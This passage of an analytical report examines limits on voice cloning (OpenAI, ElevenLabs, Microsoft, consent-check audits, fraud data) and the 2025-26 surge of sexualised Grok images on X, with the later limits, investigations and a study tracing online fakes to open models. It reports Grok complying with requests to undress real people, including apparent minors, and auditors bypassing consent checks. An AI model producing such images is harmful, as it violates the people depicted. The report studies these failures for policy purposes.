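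For more than a year, OpenAI sold speech generated by its Voice Engine model but did not give customers access to the model's ability to clone voices. In September 2023 it used the model to let ChatGPT speak, and that November it offered developers six preset voices, which it had made from short recordings of professional actors.

OpenAI then planned to give 100 developers access to the cloning feature on 7 March 2024 but postponed the launch, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, OpenAI described tests with a small group of partners and said it would not release the tool widely yet. It explained that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year."

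The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also thought any wide release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

The election can't have been the only reason for the delay, because the limit outlasted it by more than a year. In May 2025 OpenAI was still testing the tool with selected partners. On 22 December, Salama (2025) announced "broader access" in *Updates for developers building with voice*, but only for eligible customers. OpenAI said this restriction was for safety.

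### How OpenAI checks consent

By October 2026, OpenAI required customers who wanted to clone a voice from a recording to go through these steps:

1. The customer contacts OpenAI's sales team, which enables the feature for eligible organisations.
2. The speaker records a fixed sentence declaring that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's use of it. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages, and any departure from the wording makes the check fail.
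3. The customer uploads a separate sample of the speaker's voice, no longer than 60 seconds.
4. OpenAI's system compares the two recordings and rejects the request if the speakers don't match.
5. If the check succeeds, the customer can use the new voice. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

The fixed sentence makes it harder to use recordings found online. A fraudster may easily find a video of the person they want to imitate, but that person is unlikely to say OpenAI's sentence in it. The comparison is meant to stop the fraudster from reading out the sentence themselves. As with Sora's consent check for faces and voices, the person has to take part. OpenAI's documentation gives no failure rate for the comparison and doesn't mention the no-go list the company recommended in 2024.

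The check may also exclude people who would benefit from the technology. During the 2024 preview, doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video recorded for a school project. Such a patient might not be able to read a consent sentence aloud, and the documentation describes no alternative.

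OpenAI lets all API customers create a voice by describing qualities such as accent, age and pitch, without supplying a recording or passing a consent check. Each organisation can have up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI prohibits children's voices and tells customers not to request imitations of named people.

A voice generated from a description is of little use to someone posing as a victim's grandson, but it may be good enough for someone posing as a bank employee, because the victim doesn't know how that employee should sound. OpenAI's preset voices could be used the same way from 2023. A cloning limit therefore protects mainly against impersonation of people whose voices the victim would recognise.

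### ElevenLabs and the Biden robocall

ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis start-up, opened its cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, anonymous users had cloned celebrities' voices to read out racist and violent statements. ElevenLabs said that most of the malicious recordings came from free, anonymous accounts, and it restricted cloning to paying customers. It also released a classifier that lets anyone check whether its software produced a recording.

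Requiring payment gave ElevenLabs a better record of who was cloning voices, but it did not prevent the best-known political misuse. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. A political consultant had commissioned the recording from a magician, who made it with ElevenLabs' software. The magician said this took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

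The main response came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks. It made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*, and later fined the consultant $6 million, according to NBC Miami. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. By June 2024 the company had its own list of "no-go voices", but Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* reports that the list covered only candidates in American and British national elections.

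ElevenLabs has limited voice cloning to paid plans, and its free plan still excluded the feature in November 2026, according to Fora Soft, a software company. Its cheapest paid plan allowed 10 custom voices and its business plan 2,200. Because this cap rises with the price, it looks more like a way to sell larger plans than a safety measure. OpenAI instead applies a cap of 20 to each organisation.

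### Microsoft's reversal

Microsoft has withheld one voice model and published another. In June 2024 its researchers described VALL-E 2, which they said matched human speech on two standard voice-cloning tests. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it into a product or give the public access.

In August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a family of models that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation in voices copied from short samples. Microsoft disabled the project's public code page in early September, saying it had found uses inconsistent with the models' intended purpose. By then other people had copied the code and weights, and the licence allowed them to share those copies. When Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model that December, it supplied a fixed set of voices and left out the means of adding new ones, partly to reduce the risk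 of deepfakes.

ElevenLabs and Microsoft tightened their rules within weeks of a release, after seeing misuse. ElevenLabs' change applied to all its customers at once, while Microsoft's did not affect people who already had VibeVoice.

### Audits of consent checks

Three audits tested whether companies that sell voice cloning make sure the speaker has agreed. In June 2024 Proof News, an investigative news organisation, tried eight products. Most required only an account, an audio sample and a ticked box. Descript and Veed also asked users to read a script aloud, but Proof News got past both checks. Only Respeecher, which sells to film and games companies, seemed to verify permission, through an agreement that both sides sign.

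Veed's co-founder called the successful attempt on its product "an unrealistic use case" and urged other companies to improve their own security. Veed had a point about its competitors, because a fraudster whom it turns away can use a product that only requires users to tick a box.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* describes tests of six products. The researchers used existing audio of an employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a declaration. Resemble AI and Descript had technical checks, but the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's, and Descript's was only somewhat effective. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* accordingly counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports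 counts four that failed to take basic steps.

Speechify had added a script-reading step by July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America and law students at UCLA tested it again. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and the states' attorneys general, alleges that the step was ineffective. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and also used Speechify to reproduce the New Hampshire robocall's message in a copy of Biden's voice. More than two years after the robocall, someone blocked by ElevenLabs' no-go list could still have made the same recording with Speechify.

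| Audit | Products | Products requiring more than a declaration | Checks with no weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News, June 2024 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Consumer Reports, March 2025 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Consumer Federation of America, July 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The one success in the table is weaker than it looks, because Proof News describes Respeecher's procedure but does not report trying to deceive the company. The samples are also small and overlap. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that Consumer Reports relied partly on information from the companies, some of which did not respond. None of the audits included OpenAI's consent check.

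The audits also don't measure how many casual users a weak check discourages, because the testers had already decided to persist. A script-reading step that a journalist can get past might still stop someone who wants to clone a friend's voice as a joke.

### Open voice models

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, anyone could already download a cloning model. In November 2023, the start-up Coqui had published XTTS-v2, which needed about six seconds of audio to clone a voice. Coqui announced two months later that it was closing, but its model remained available.

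Newer models need even less audio. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, published in January 2026, needs three seconds. Its larger version has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a twentieth of what the video model MiniMax H3 needs. Many gaming computers have enough graphics memory for that. Kyutai's Pocket TTS, with about 100 million parameters, can run on a laptop's main processor without a graphics card.

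Some of these models come from companies that also sell hosted cloning. Resemble AI, one of the two companies with a technical check in the Consumer Reports test, published an open-weight cloning model called Chatterbox two months after the results appeared. Chatterbox adds a watermark to its output but doesn't require the speaker's consent. ByteDance and Mistral published speech models without the component needed to clone new voices, but a fraudster can use a complete model such as Chatterbox instead.

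Research suggests that listeners struggle to recognise good voice clones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real or artificial, they correctly identified artificial voices only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

That study used clones from ElevenLabs, so it doesn't show how convincing the open models are. But its participants knew they were in an experiment and could listen carefully. A frightened parent has a harder time detecting a fake, particularly because an ordinary phone line removes much of the detail that might reveal it. An open model that sounds slightly worse than ElevenLabs in a laboratory may be just as effective on the phone.

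### Fraud figures before and after cloning

If public cloning tools had caused a surge in impersonation fraud, reports of it might have grown faster after January 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, counted older adults who reported losing at least $10,000 to someone posing as a business or government agency (FTC, 2025). The FBI counts people over 60 who reported "grandparent scams", in which a caller pretends to be a relative in urgent need of money.

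| Year | Voice-cloning releases | Older adults' reports of $10,000+ losses (FTC) | Change from previous year | Grandparent-scam reports from over-60s (FBI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | 3,516 | +96% | Over 450 |
| 2022 | OpenAI develops Voice Engine but withholds cloning | 5,559 | +58% | Almost 400 |
| 2023 | ElevenLabs opens to the public; Coqui publishes XTTS-v2 | 7,091 | +28% | 200 |
| 2024 | OpenAI previews Voice Engine to selected partners | 8,269 | +17% | Not available |

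The FTC's count of impersonation fraud grew fastest before cloning tools became widely available, so the fraud was already growing quickly for other reasons. A rise in the total after 2023 is therefore weak evidence about cloning. The earlier growth doesn't show that cloning was harmless, because the total includes callers posing as a bank or tax office, who rarely need a particular person's voice.

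Grandparent scams are a better test, since the victim knows the relative's voice. The FBI's *2021 IC3 Elder Fraud Report* puts losses at about $6.5 million, and its *2022 Elder Fraud Report* puts them at $3.8 million. The number of complaints had fallen to 200 by 2023, the first year of easy public cloning, according to InvestmentNews' *US seniors lost a reported $1.2B to investment fraud in 2023*.

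The fall is surprising, but the numbers are too small and incomplete to show that these scams became rarer. People report voluntarily, and many who lose money in a phone call may never contact an internet crime centre. The FBI's *2023 IC3 Elder Fraud Annual Report* also says that only about half of that year's complaints included the victim's age. The figures do show that grandparent scams were already costing people millions before cloning was easy, when callers relied on acting, bad phone lines and panic.

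Losses from impersonation of all kinds have continued to rise. The FTC (2026) put them at $2.95 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. When it announced the 2025 figures, the agency didn't mention AI or voice cloning, or give a separate total for callers posing as relatives.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mention AI, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The FBI began counting these complaints in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses, but these cases can involve chatbots, fake videos or celebrity voices, and the total isn't broken down by these types.

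Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams, an FBI category that includes calls imitating a loved one in trouble. Even if all of these scams used cloned voices, they would account for less than 1% of the AI-related losses. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-related business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments. Some fraudsters used cloned voices, but others used AI only to write emails.

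The true figures for cloning are probably higher. The FBI warns that many victims don't realise AI played a part, though others may blame AI for a voice that was only a good impression. Even victims who correctly identify a clone can't know whether the caller used ElevenLabs, Speechify or a downloaded model, so the FBI's count can't measure what any one company's limit prevented.

### What withholding Voice Engine achieved

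OpenAI's restraint probably did little to reduce organised fraud. On the day of the preview, the Associated Press reported that several start-ups already sold such tools (*OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice*, 2024). ElevenLabs charged $5 a month in 2024. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, but the Consumer Federation of America says the company always charges for a full year, which comes to $228. The grandparent scams that people over 60 reported to the FBI in 2021 brought in an average of about $14,000 each. A fraudster expecting that much could easily afford a subscription, so the displacement rate for fraud was probably close to 1.

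Fraudsters who can't get a clone can also go back to acting. The benefit of stopping clones is therefore smaller than the number of frauds that use them:

**victims added by cloning = calls × (success rate with a clone − success rate without one)**

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 calls posing as relatives, and 1.5% succeed with a cloned voice but only 1% with an acted one. Cloning would then produce 150 victims. If every cloning tool disappeared and the fraudsters acted the voices in the same calls, there would be 100 victims, or 50 fewer. These percentages are invented, and no official source gives the real ones. Cloning might also let fraudsters make more calls, so removing it could prevent more than 50 frauds.

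The case for OpenAI's limit is stronger for casual misuse, such as humiliating a classmate or making a friend appear to say something offensive. BGR argued in 2025 that putting the tool in ChatGPT would invite this, and cited what users had done with ChatGPT's new image generator. ElevenLabs' free public launch in 2023 supports that prediction, since abuse appeared within days. OpenAI would have offered cloning to a much larger audience. Many people who would have tried it in ChatGPT probably never looked for another tool. But fraud statistics don't cover pranks and bullying, so nobody knows how many such clones the limit prevented.

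OpenAI also wanted the preview to give society time to prepare. It urged banks to stop verifying customers' identity by voice, but in July 2025, more than a year later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that some financial institutions still did so. A year after the preview, four of the six cloning companies in the Consumer Reports test were still not following OpenAI's advice to verify speakers and asked only for a declaration.

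Open models limit what even an industry-wide rule could achieve. Claburn reported in *The Register* that the researcher behind the Consumer Reports study acknowledged that these models complicate matters, but still thought it worthwhile to press companies for better safeguards. That is reasonable if many fraudsters use hosted products because they are easier to use. A common standard would at least force those fraudsters to find someone who can run an open model.

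### Differences from image generators

Open models weaken limits on voice cloning more than limits on image generation. An image model usually needs an adapter to depict a private person, but the newest voice models can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, without further training. Many people have posted that much speech online. Civitai could remove thousands of adapters that depicted real women, but deleting files of particular voices would not stop anyone with a general cloning model, because the model doesn't need a separate file for each victim.

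Misuse of cloned voices is also harder to observe than misuse of generated images. Fake sexual images often appear on websites or social networks, where researchers can count them and victims can ask for their removal. A fraudulent call may have only one listener and leave no recording. Phone companies can detect a campaign of thousands of identical calls, like the one in New Hampshire, but they don't listen to individual conversations. ElevenLabs' classifier identified one of Proof News' clones with 98% certainty, but a victim can't use it without a recording, and it is designed to detect only ElevenLabs' own output.

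Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer in Philadelphia, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from someone who sounded like his son. The caller was crying and said he was in jail after a car accident that injured a pregnant woman. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Schildhorn was about to wire money to a supposed attorney when his real son phoned.

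## Grok: what happened when limits were absent and then added

xAI's chatbot Grok posted the sexualised pictures it made in the winter of 2025–26 publicly on X, so outsiders can study them much more easily than phone fraud, which leaves little to count. X then imposed two limits within a week. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on capability limits, although several other things changed at the same time.

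### From "spicy mode" to the January limits

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced a "spicy mode" that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that X users were also asking Grok to undress people in photographs. They only had to mention Grok's account in a reply to someone's post. The practice began before spicy mode, since Ding and colleagues cite a May 2025 article about it from the news site 404 Media.

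xAI had few people working to prevent this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

The state of Virginia says in a lawsuit that xAI made image generation and editing available to all users in December (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs (The Independent, *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*). Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

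On 9 January 2026 (8 January according to The New York Times), X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The British government called the change "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend.

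X announced a stricter limit on 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people, but only where the images are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

### How many images Grok made

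The best evidence on how many images Grok posted comes from a New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

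Those totals include harmless pictures. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is nearly six times the number of images of any kind in the earlier nine days.

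Results differ for three other groups of images, mostly because researchers counted different things. The hourly rates for The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation, are their totals divided by the hours covered.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images | Images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | Not estimated |
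| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% | About 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 65% | About 11,400 |

Bloomberg first reported the count by Oh, an independent researcher, on 7 January (one version is Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). Her figures imply that Grok posted about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, while Tweet Binder's total implies more than 20,000. She may have captured only part of Grok's output, in which case her count of 6,700 is too low.

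CCDH classified 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images. With a sample this large, chance would rarely move the share by more than 0.7 percentage points. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate more, because it included people in swimwear. CCDH also did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether an image was an edit of a real photograph or whether the person in it had agreed.

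The estimate for children is less precise because CCDH found only 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Scaling up gives a total of 23,338, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle describes all of these as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH counted "sexualised" images, some of which may fall outside the legal definition.

There is better evidence that many of the people depicted had not consented. For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These percentages also cover questions and other requests; at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for images. Bouchaud also found that only 6% of Grok's images showed recognisable public figures. Most of the others probably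 showed ordinary users or minor influencers, whom a list of blocked names would not have protected.

### Why the volume jumped

Nudify apps and open-weight models already existed, so the surge suggests that many people who could have used another tool started making these images only when they could do so by replying to a post.

The missing limit only partly explains the surge. Grok had complied with requests to undress people since at least May, but at a far lower volume. In late December the feature became easier to use and much better known.

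It is difficult to separate the effect of the editing feature from that of Musk's post publicising it, but the volume had apparently begun to rise when X introduced the feature, before Musk's post. CCDH's figure of 4.6 million images includes 29 and 30 December, while The New York Times' figure of 4.4 million starts on the 31st. If the two are comparable, Grok made roughly 200,000 images on those two days, more than half of the 311,762 it made in the nine days before the post. Both totals are rounded, so this is a rough estimate.

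Oh compared Grok with the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes, which averaged 79 new images an hour. If that figure is the average for each site, the five together received 395 an hour, about 6% of Grok's 6,700. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with MrDeepFakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

These comparisons show that Grok was by far the largest public source, but not that it made the most images. Nudify services deliver pictures privately, so researchers can't count them. Graphika counted an average of about 33,000 visitors an hour to 34 such services in September 2023. If one in five visitors had made a single picture, the services would have matched Oh's figure for Grok.

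Many of Grok's pictures on X also differed from the fake nudes that nudify services produce, because they showed women in bikinis. A woman who finds a stranger's bikini edit under her own post may still feel violated, and AI Forensics argues that the law should also cover non-explicit images, such as one that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. But someone who asked Grok for a bikini edit as a joke might never have wanted a nude, so not every Grok user was a potential customer of a nudify service.

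The data on users partly support the idea that casual abusers matter. About 8,500 accounts requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, an average of 2.4 each. Of the 20 accounts that made the most requests in CIR's one-hour sample from 7 January, six had joined X in 2025 and the rest were older, so most of the heaviest users had evidently not signed up just to make these requests.

### What the two limits did

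AI Forensics repeated its measurement after X began restricting Grok. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10%. Verified users, who pay for their status on X, made 22% of the images before the paid-only rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

On 14 January, when X announced the block on revealing edits, AI Forensics was already finishing its measurement. Either X had switched on new filters before announcing them, or the paid-only rule caused the fall by removing most of the people who made such images.

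The second explanation is arithmetically possible. Suppose *v* is the share of verified users' images that showed minimal attire before the rule, and *u* is the share for everyone else. Then

**0.22*v* + 0.78*u* = 0.53**

If verified users' share had always been 10%, *u* would have to be about 65%, making free users more than six times as likely as subscribers to ask for such images. That seems implausible. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. AI Forensics concludes that X had installed some safeguards, and these are the more likely explanation for most of the fall.

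Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok "largely ignored" requests to dress women in bikinis. People were therefore still making these requests, and the limit was stopping them. Some people may also have lost interest in the joke, which could have reduced the share too. The limit was narrow, because Grok still produced pictures of women in other close-fitting clothes.

The share also doesn't reflect the fall in the total number of images. The New York Times reports that the paid-only rule reduced this number significantly, but gives no figure. If subscribers kept making as many images as before and nobody new subscribed, 22 images would remain for every 100 made before the rule. If 10% of those showed minimal attire, the number of such images would fall from 53 to about 2, a 96% reduction. New subscriptions would make the reduction smaller.

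Opinions differed on whether payment was a useful limit on its own. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that abusers could give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that a month's subscription was "not a robust solution." CIR agreed that some people could hide their identity by paying in cryptocurrency, but thought even this would be a much higher barrier for casual abusers. The two views are compatible, because Ajder was mainly concerned with identifying determined offenders and CIR with discouraging casual ones.

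A simple filter on requests, in place from the start, would have stopped many first attempts at abuse, even though users would then have changed their wording. More than half of the abusive requests in CIR's sample contained similar or repeated language that served only to undress or degrade someone. The sample probably overstates this repetition because CIR searched for particular keywords.

### Grok's website and app

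Neither January limit fully covered Grok's own website and app, where people could make images privately. CIR found that after X introduced the paid-only rule, the website still required no login or payment, and that when it asked for a user's age, ticking a box was enough. A CIR employee used the website to sexualise a childhood photograph of themselves without showing any identification.

Images from these channels could also be more explicit than those on X. AI Forensics and *Wired* reported full nudity and sexual acts in images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. On 19 January, after both limits were in place, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to depict minors, and AI Forensics passed that material to the French authorities.

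The 2,000 conversations can't be used to estimate how often Grok's users abused it. AI Forensics doesn't explain how it selected them, and spicy mode allowed adult content, so many of the images may have shown invented people. But the conversations do show that the restrictions on X had not removed Grok's underlying ability.

Later tests gave mixed results. Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* reports that Grok refused when Euronews asked it for a sexual image on 20 January, but one refusal is weak evidence of the overall failure rate. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test, in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts. Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented. The same story, also published as the Irish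 Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing a flood of such images.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones, so the finding doesn't show that the January filters had stopped working.

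### Where the users went

Researchers have apparently not published data on what blocked users did next, so the displacement rate for the Grok limits is unknown. Some probably gave up, some subscribed, and others may have moved to Grok's website, a nudify service or an open model.

The closest substitute for Grok on X was Grok's own website, where a user who lost access on 9 January could get more explicit results for free. That alone may have made displacement high, so a high rate would be weak evidence of what happens when a company closes all of its channels at once.

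Probably only a small part of the misuse moved to public forums. The New York Times' estimate amounts to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day on X. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues began to monitor about two weeks later received fewer than 600 images and videos a day. Private use could have risen by far more without anyone noticing.

Even if every blocked user had moved to Grok's website, victims might have been somewhat better off. On X, Grok posted its edit in the same public conversation as the victim's photograph, where her followers could see it. An image made on the website stays private unless the user shares it. The benefit to victims depends on how much of the harm comes from distribution.

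To measure displacement, someone would need daily usage counts for Grok's website and for nudify services, from before 9 January until several weeks after the 14th. xAI has the counts for Grok. Web-traffic companies could estimate visits to the nudify services, but visits would not show how many pictures people made.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators began to act within days, but the main cases in Britain and the European Union are still undecided. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's block on intimate images "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. By 14 October, it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18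 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom has less power over Grok's own website. dig.watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's web and mobile apps. These laws gave xAI a stronger reason to restrict the public account than the private channels.

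The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." The European Commission had not decided its case when she wrote on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. She questions whether new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

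xAI has argued that responsibility lies with the people who misuse Grok. In July it sued a man who had used it to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Suing one user may deter others, but it does nothing to prevent the next image.

Later that month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Users had made sexualised images of her after she criticised Musk and Grok. She is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and her lawyers say nobody has previously applied privacy law directly to an AI developer in this way (InternetUA, 2026, *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok*). If she wins,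 other private individuals could use the same argument without the backing of a film studio or union.

Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI (by then SpaceX Super Intelligence) and related companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that the paid-only rule did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable." It also alleges that X misled the public about the January changes, because people could still make such images with the app and website. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that it acts against users who try to break them.

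Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and intends to prove the number of violations at trial. If the case gets that far, the company may have to disclose records showing how many images people made privately after the limits on X took effect.

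## Which tools produce the abusive and deceptive media found online

People made a lot of abusive material with Grok, a hosted product that allowed it. Most large hosted products try to prevent such use, and on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, most of the fake sexual material appears to come from open-weight models. The limits on hosted products may explain this, but dedicated abusers may also prefer open models for other reasons. The tools used to make political fakes are harder to identify.

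### How the 4chan study counted fakes

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 discussion threads from the board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Many of the 49,874 images and videos in the threads were ordinary photographs attached to requests, so the researchers needed software to pick out the fakes.

The researchers first used a classifier to discard images without sexual content. A commercial detector from Hive AI then labelled 13,539 of the remaining images as AI-generated. This detector can miss a real photograph in which someone has replaced only the clothing, so the researchers trained their own classifier for such edits and found another 2,363. They also treated the 8,203 videos as fakes after checking a sample, which brought the total to 24,105 items.

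The researchers had only 206 images to train and test the classifier for edited photographs. It made no mistakes on the 42 test images, but a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of doing the same. The images it found make up only 10% of the items, so false alarms could not have inflated the total by much.

### Tracing the fakes to generators

Hive AI's detector also ranks the generators most likely to have made an image. Cui and colleagues assigned each wholly generated image to the top-ranked generator. For videos, they ran the detector on five frames and took the majority result. They left out edited photographs because the detector is unreliable on them.

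| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | Stable Diffusion family, 42.4% | Wan, 66.5% |
| Second | Flux, 15.3% | HunyuanVideo, 7.3% |
| All others | 42.3% | 26.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly different figure for the Stable Diffusion family, 42.7%. All four named families are open-weight, and together they account for about 64% of the items the researchers tried to trace. If the detector was right, hosted products made at most 42.3% of the images and 26.2% of the videos. Their true share is probably lower, because the items not attributed to the four families likely include some made with other open models. Cui and colleagues saw some links to Grok and Meta AI in the threads, but only a few cases of people getting around the restrictions of general-purpose products.

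The accuracy of these shares depends on how often the detector identifies the right generator, which Cui and colleagues don't report. A detector may attribute the output of an unfamiliar or heavily modified model to one it was trained to recognize. People can also combine tools, for example by making a picture with one generator and animating it with another, and a single label can't describe both steps.

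The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let *s* be a generator's true share, *t* the proportion of its output that the detector labels correctly, and *f* the proportion of other output that the detector wrongly attributes to it. Then

**measured share = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f***

The table applies this formula with invented error rates to find the true shares that would produce the measured ones.

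| Correct labels (*t*) | False labels (*f*) | True share of Wan in videos | True share of Stable Diffusion in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 71% | 41% |
| 90% | 30% | 61% | 21% |

The finding about video is more robust than the one about images, because Wan would account for most of the videos in either case, while Stable Diffusion's share of the images could be half the measured figure.

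The fine-tuned models that users shared in the threads also support the general result for images, and this evidence doesn't depend on Hive AI's detector. Links that still worked led to 4,216 models, of which 35.9% were based on SDXL, a later member of the Stable Diffusion family, and 29.5% on Flux. Flux's share of these models is nearly twice its share of the images, possibly because the detector missed some Flux images or because people used the Flux models less.

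### Private people as targets

Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, including 53.5% of the images and 60.3% of the videos. They counted actors, singers, politicians and athletes as celebrities, and any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

The researchers describe this as a shift because earlier studies had put the share of private targets at 4.7%. But much of the earlier research covered platforms that favoured famous targets, such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. Because the studies covered different platforms as well as different years, comparing them can't show how much abusers' behaviour has changed.

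The researchers used two AI agents based on Google's Gemini to separate celebrities from private people, with one agent checking the other's answers. The agents classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If errors were as common in the full collection, and all of them were celebrities mistaken for private people, the true share of private targets would be about 44% instead of 55.8%. The requests give stronger evidence because 75% of the 16,876 requests were for fakes of private people, which would still be a clear majority in the same worst case.

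The choice of generator also differed between celebrities and private people. The detector attributed 36.4% of celebrity images to SDXL but only 18.2% of images of private people, probably because others had already made and shared SDXL adapters for many celebrities. For video, Wan's share was higher for private people (70.7%) than for celebrities (61.0%). Image-to-video models can work from one photograph, so a private person can be targeted without an adapter of her face. Limits on uploaded photographs would therefore matter more to her than removing celebrity adapters.

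### A small core of producers

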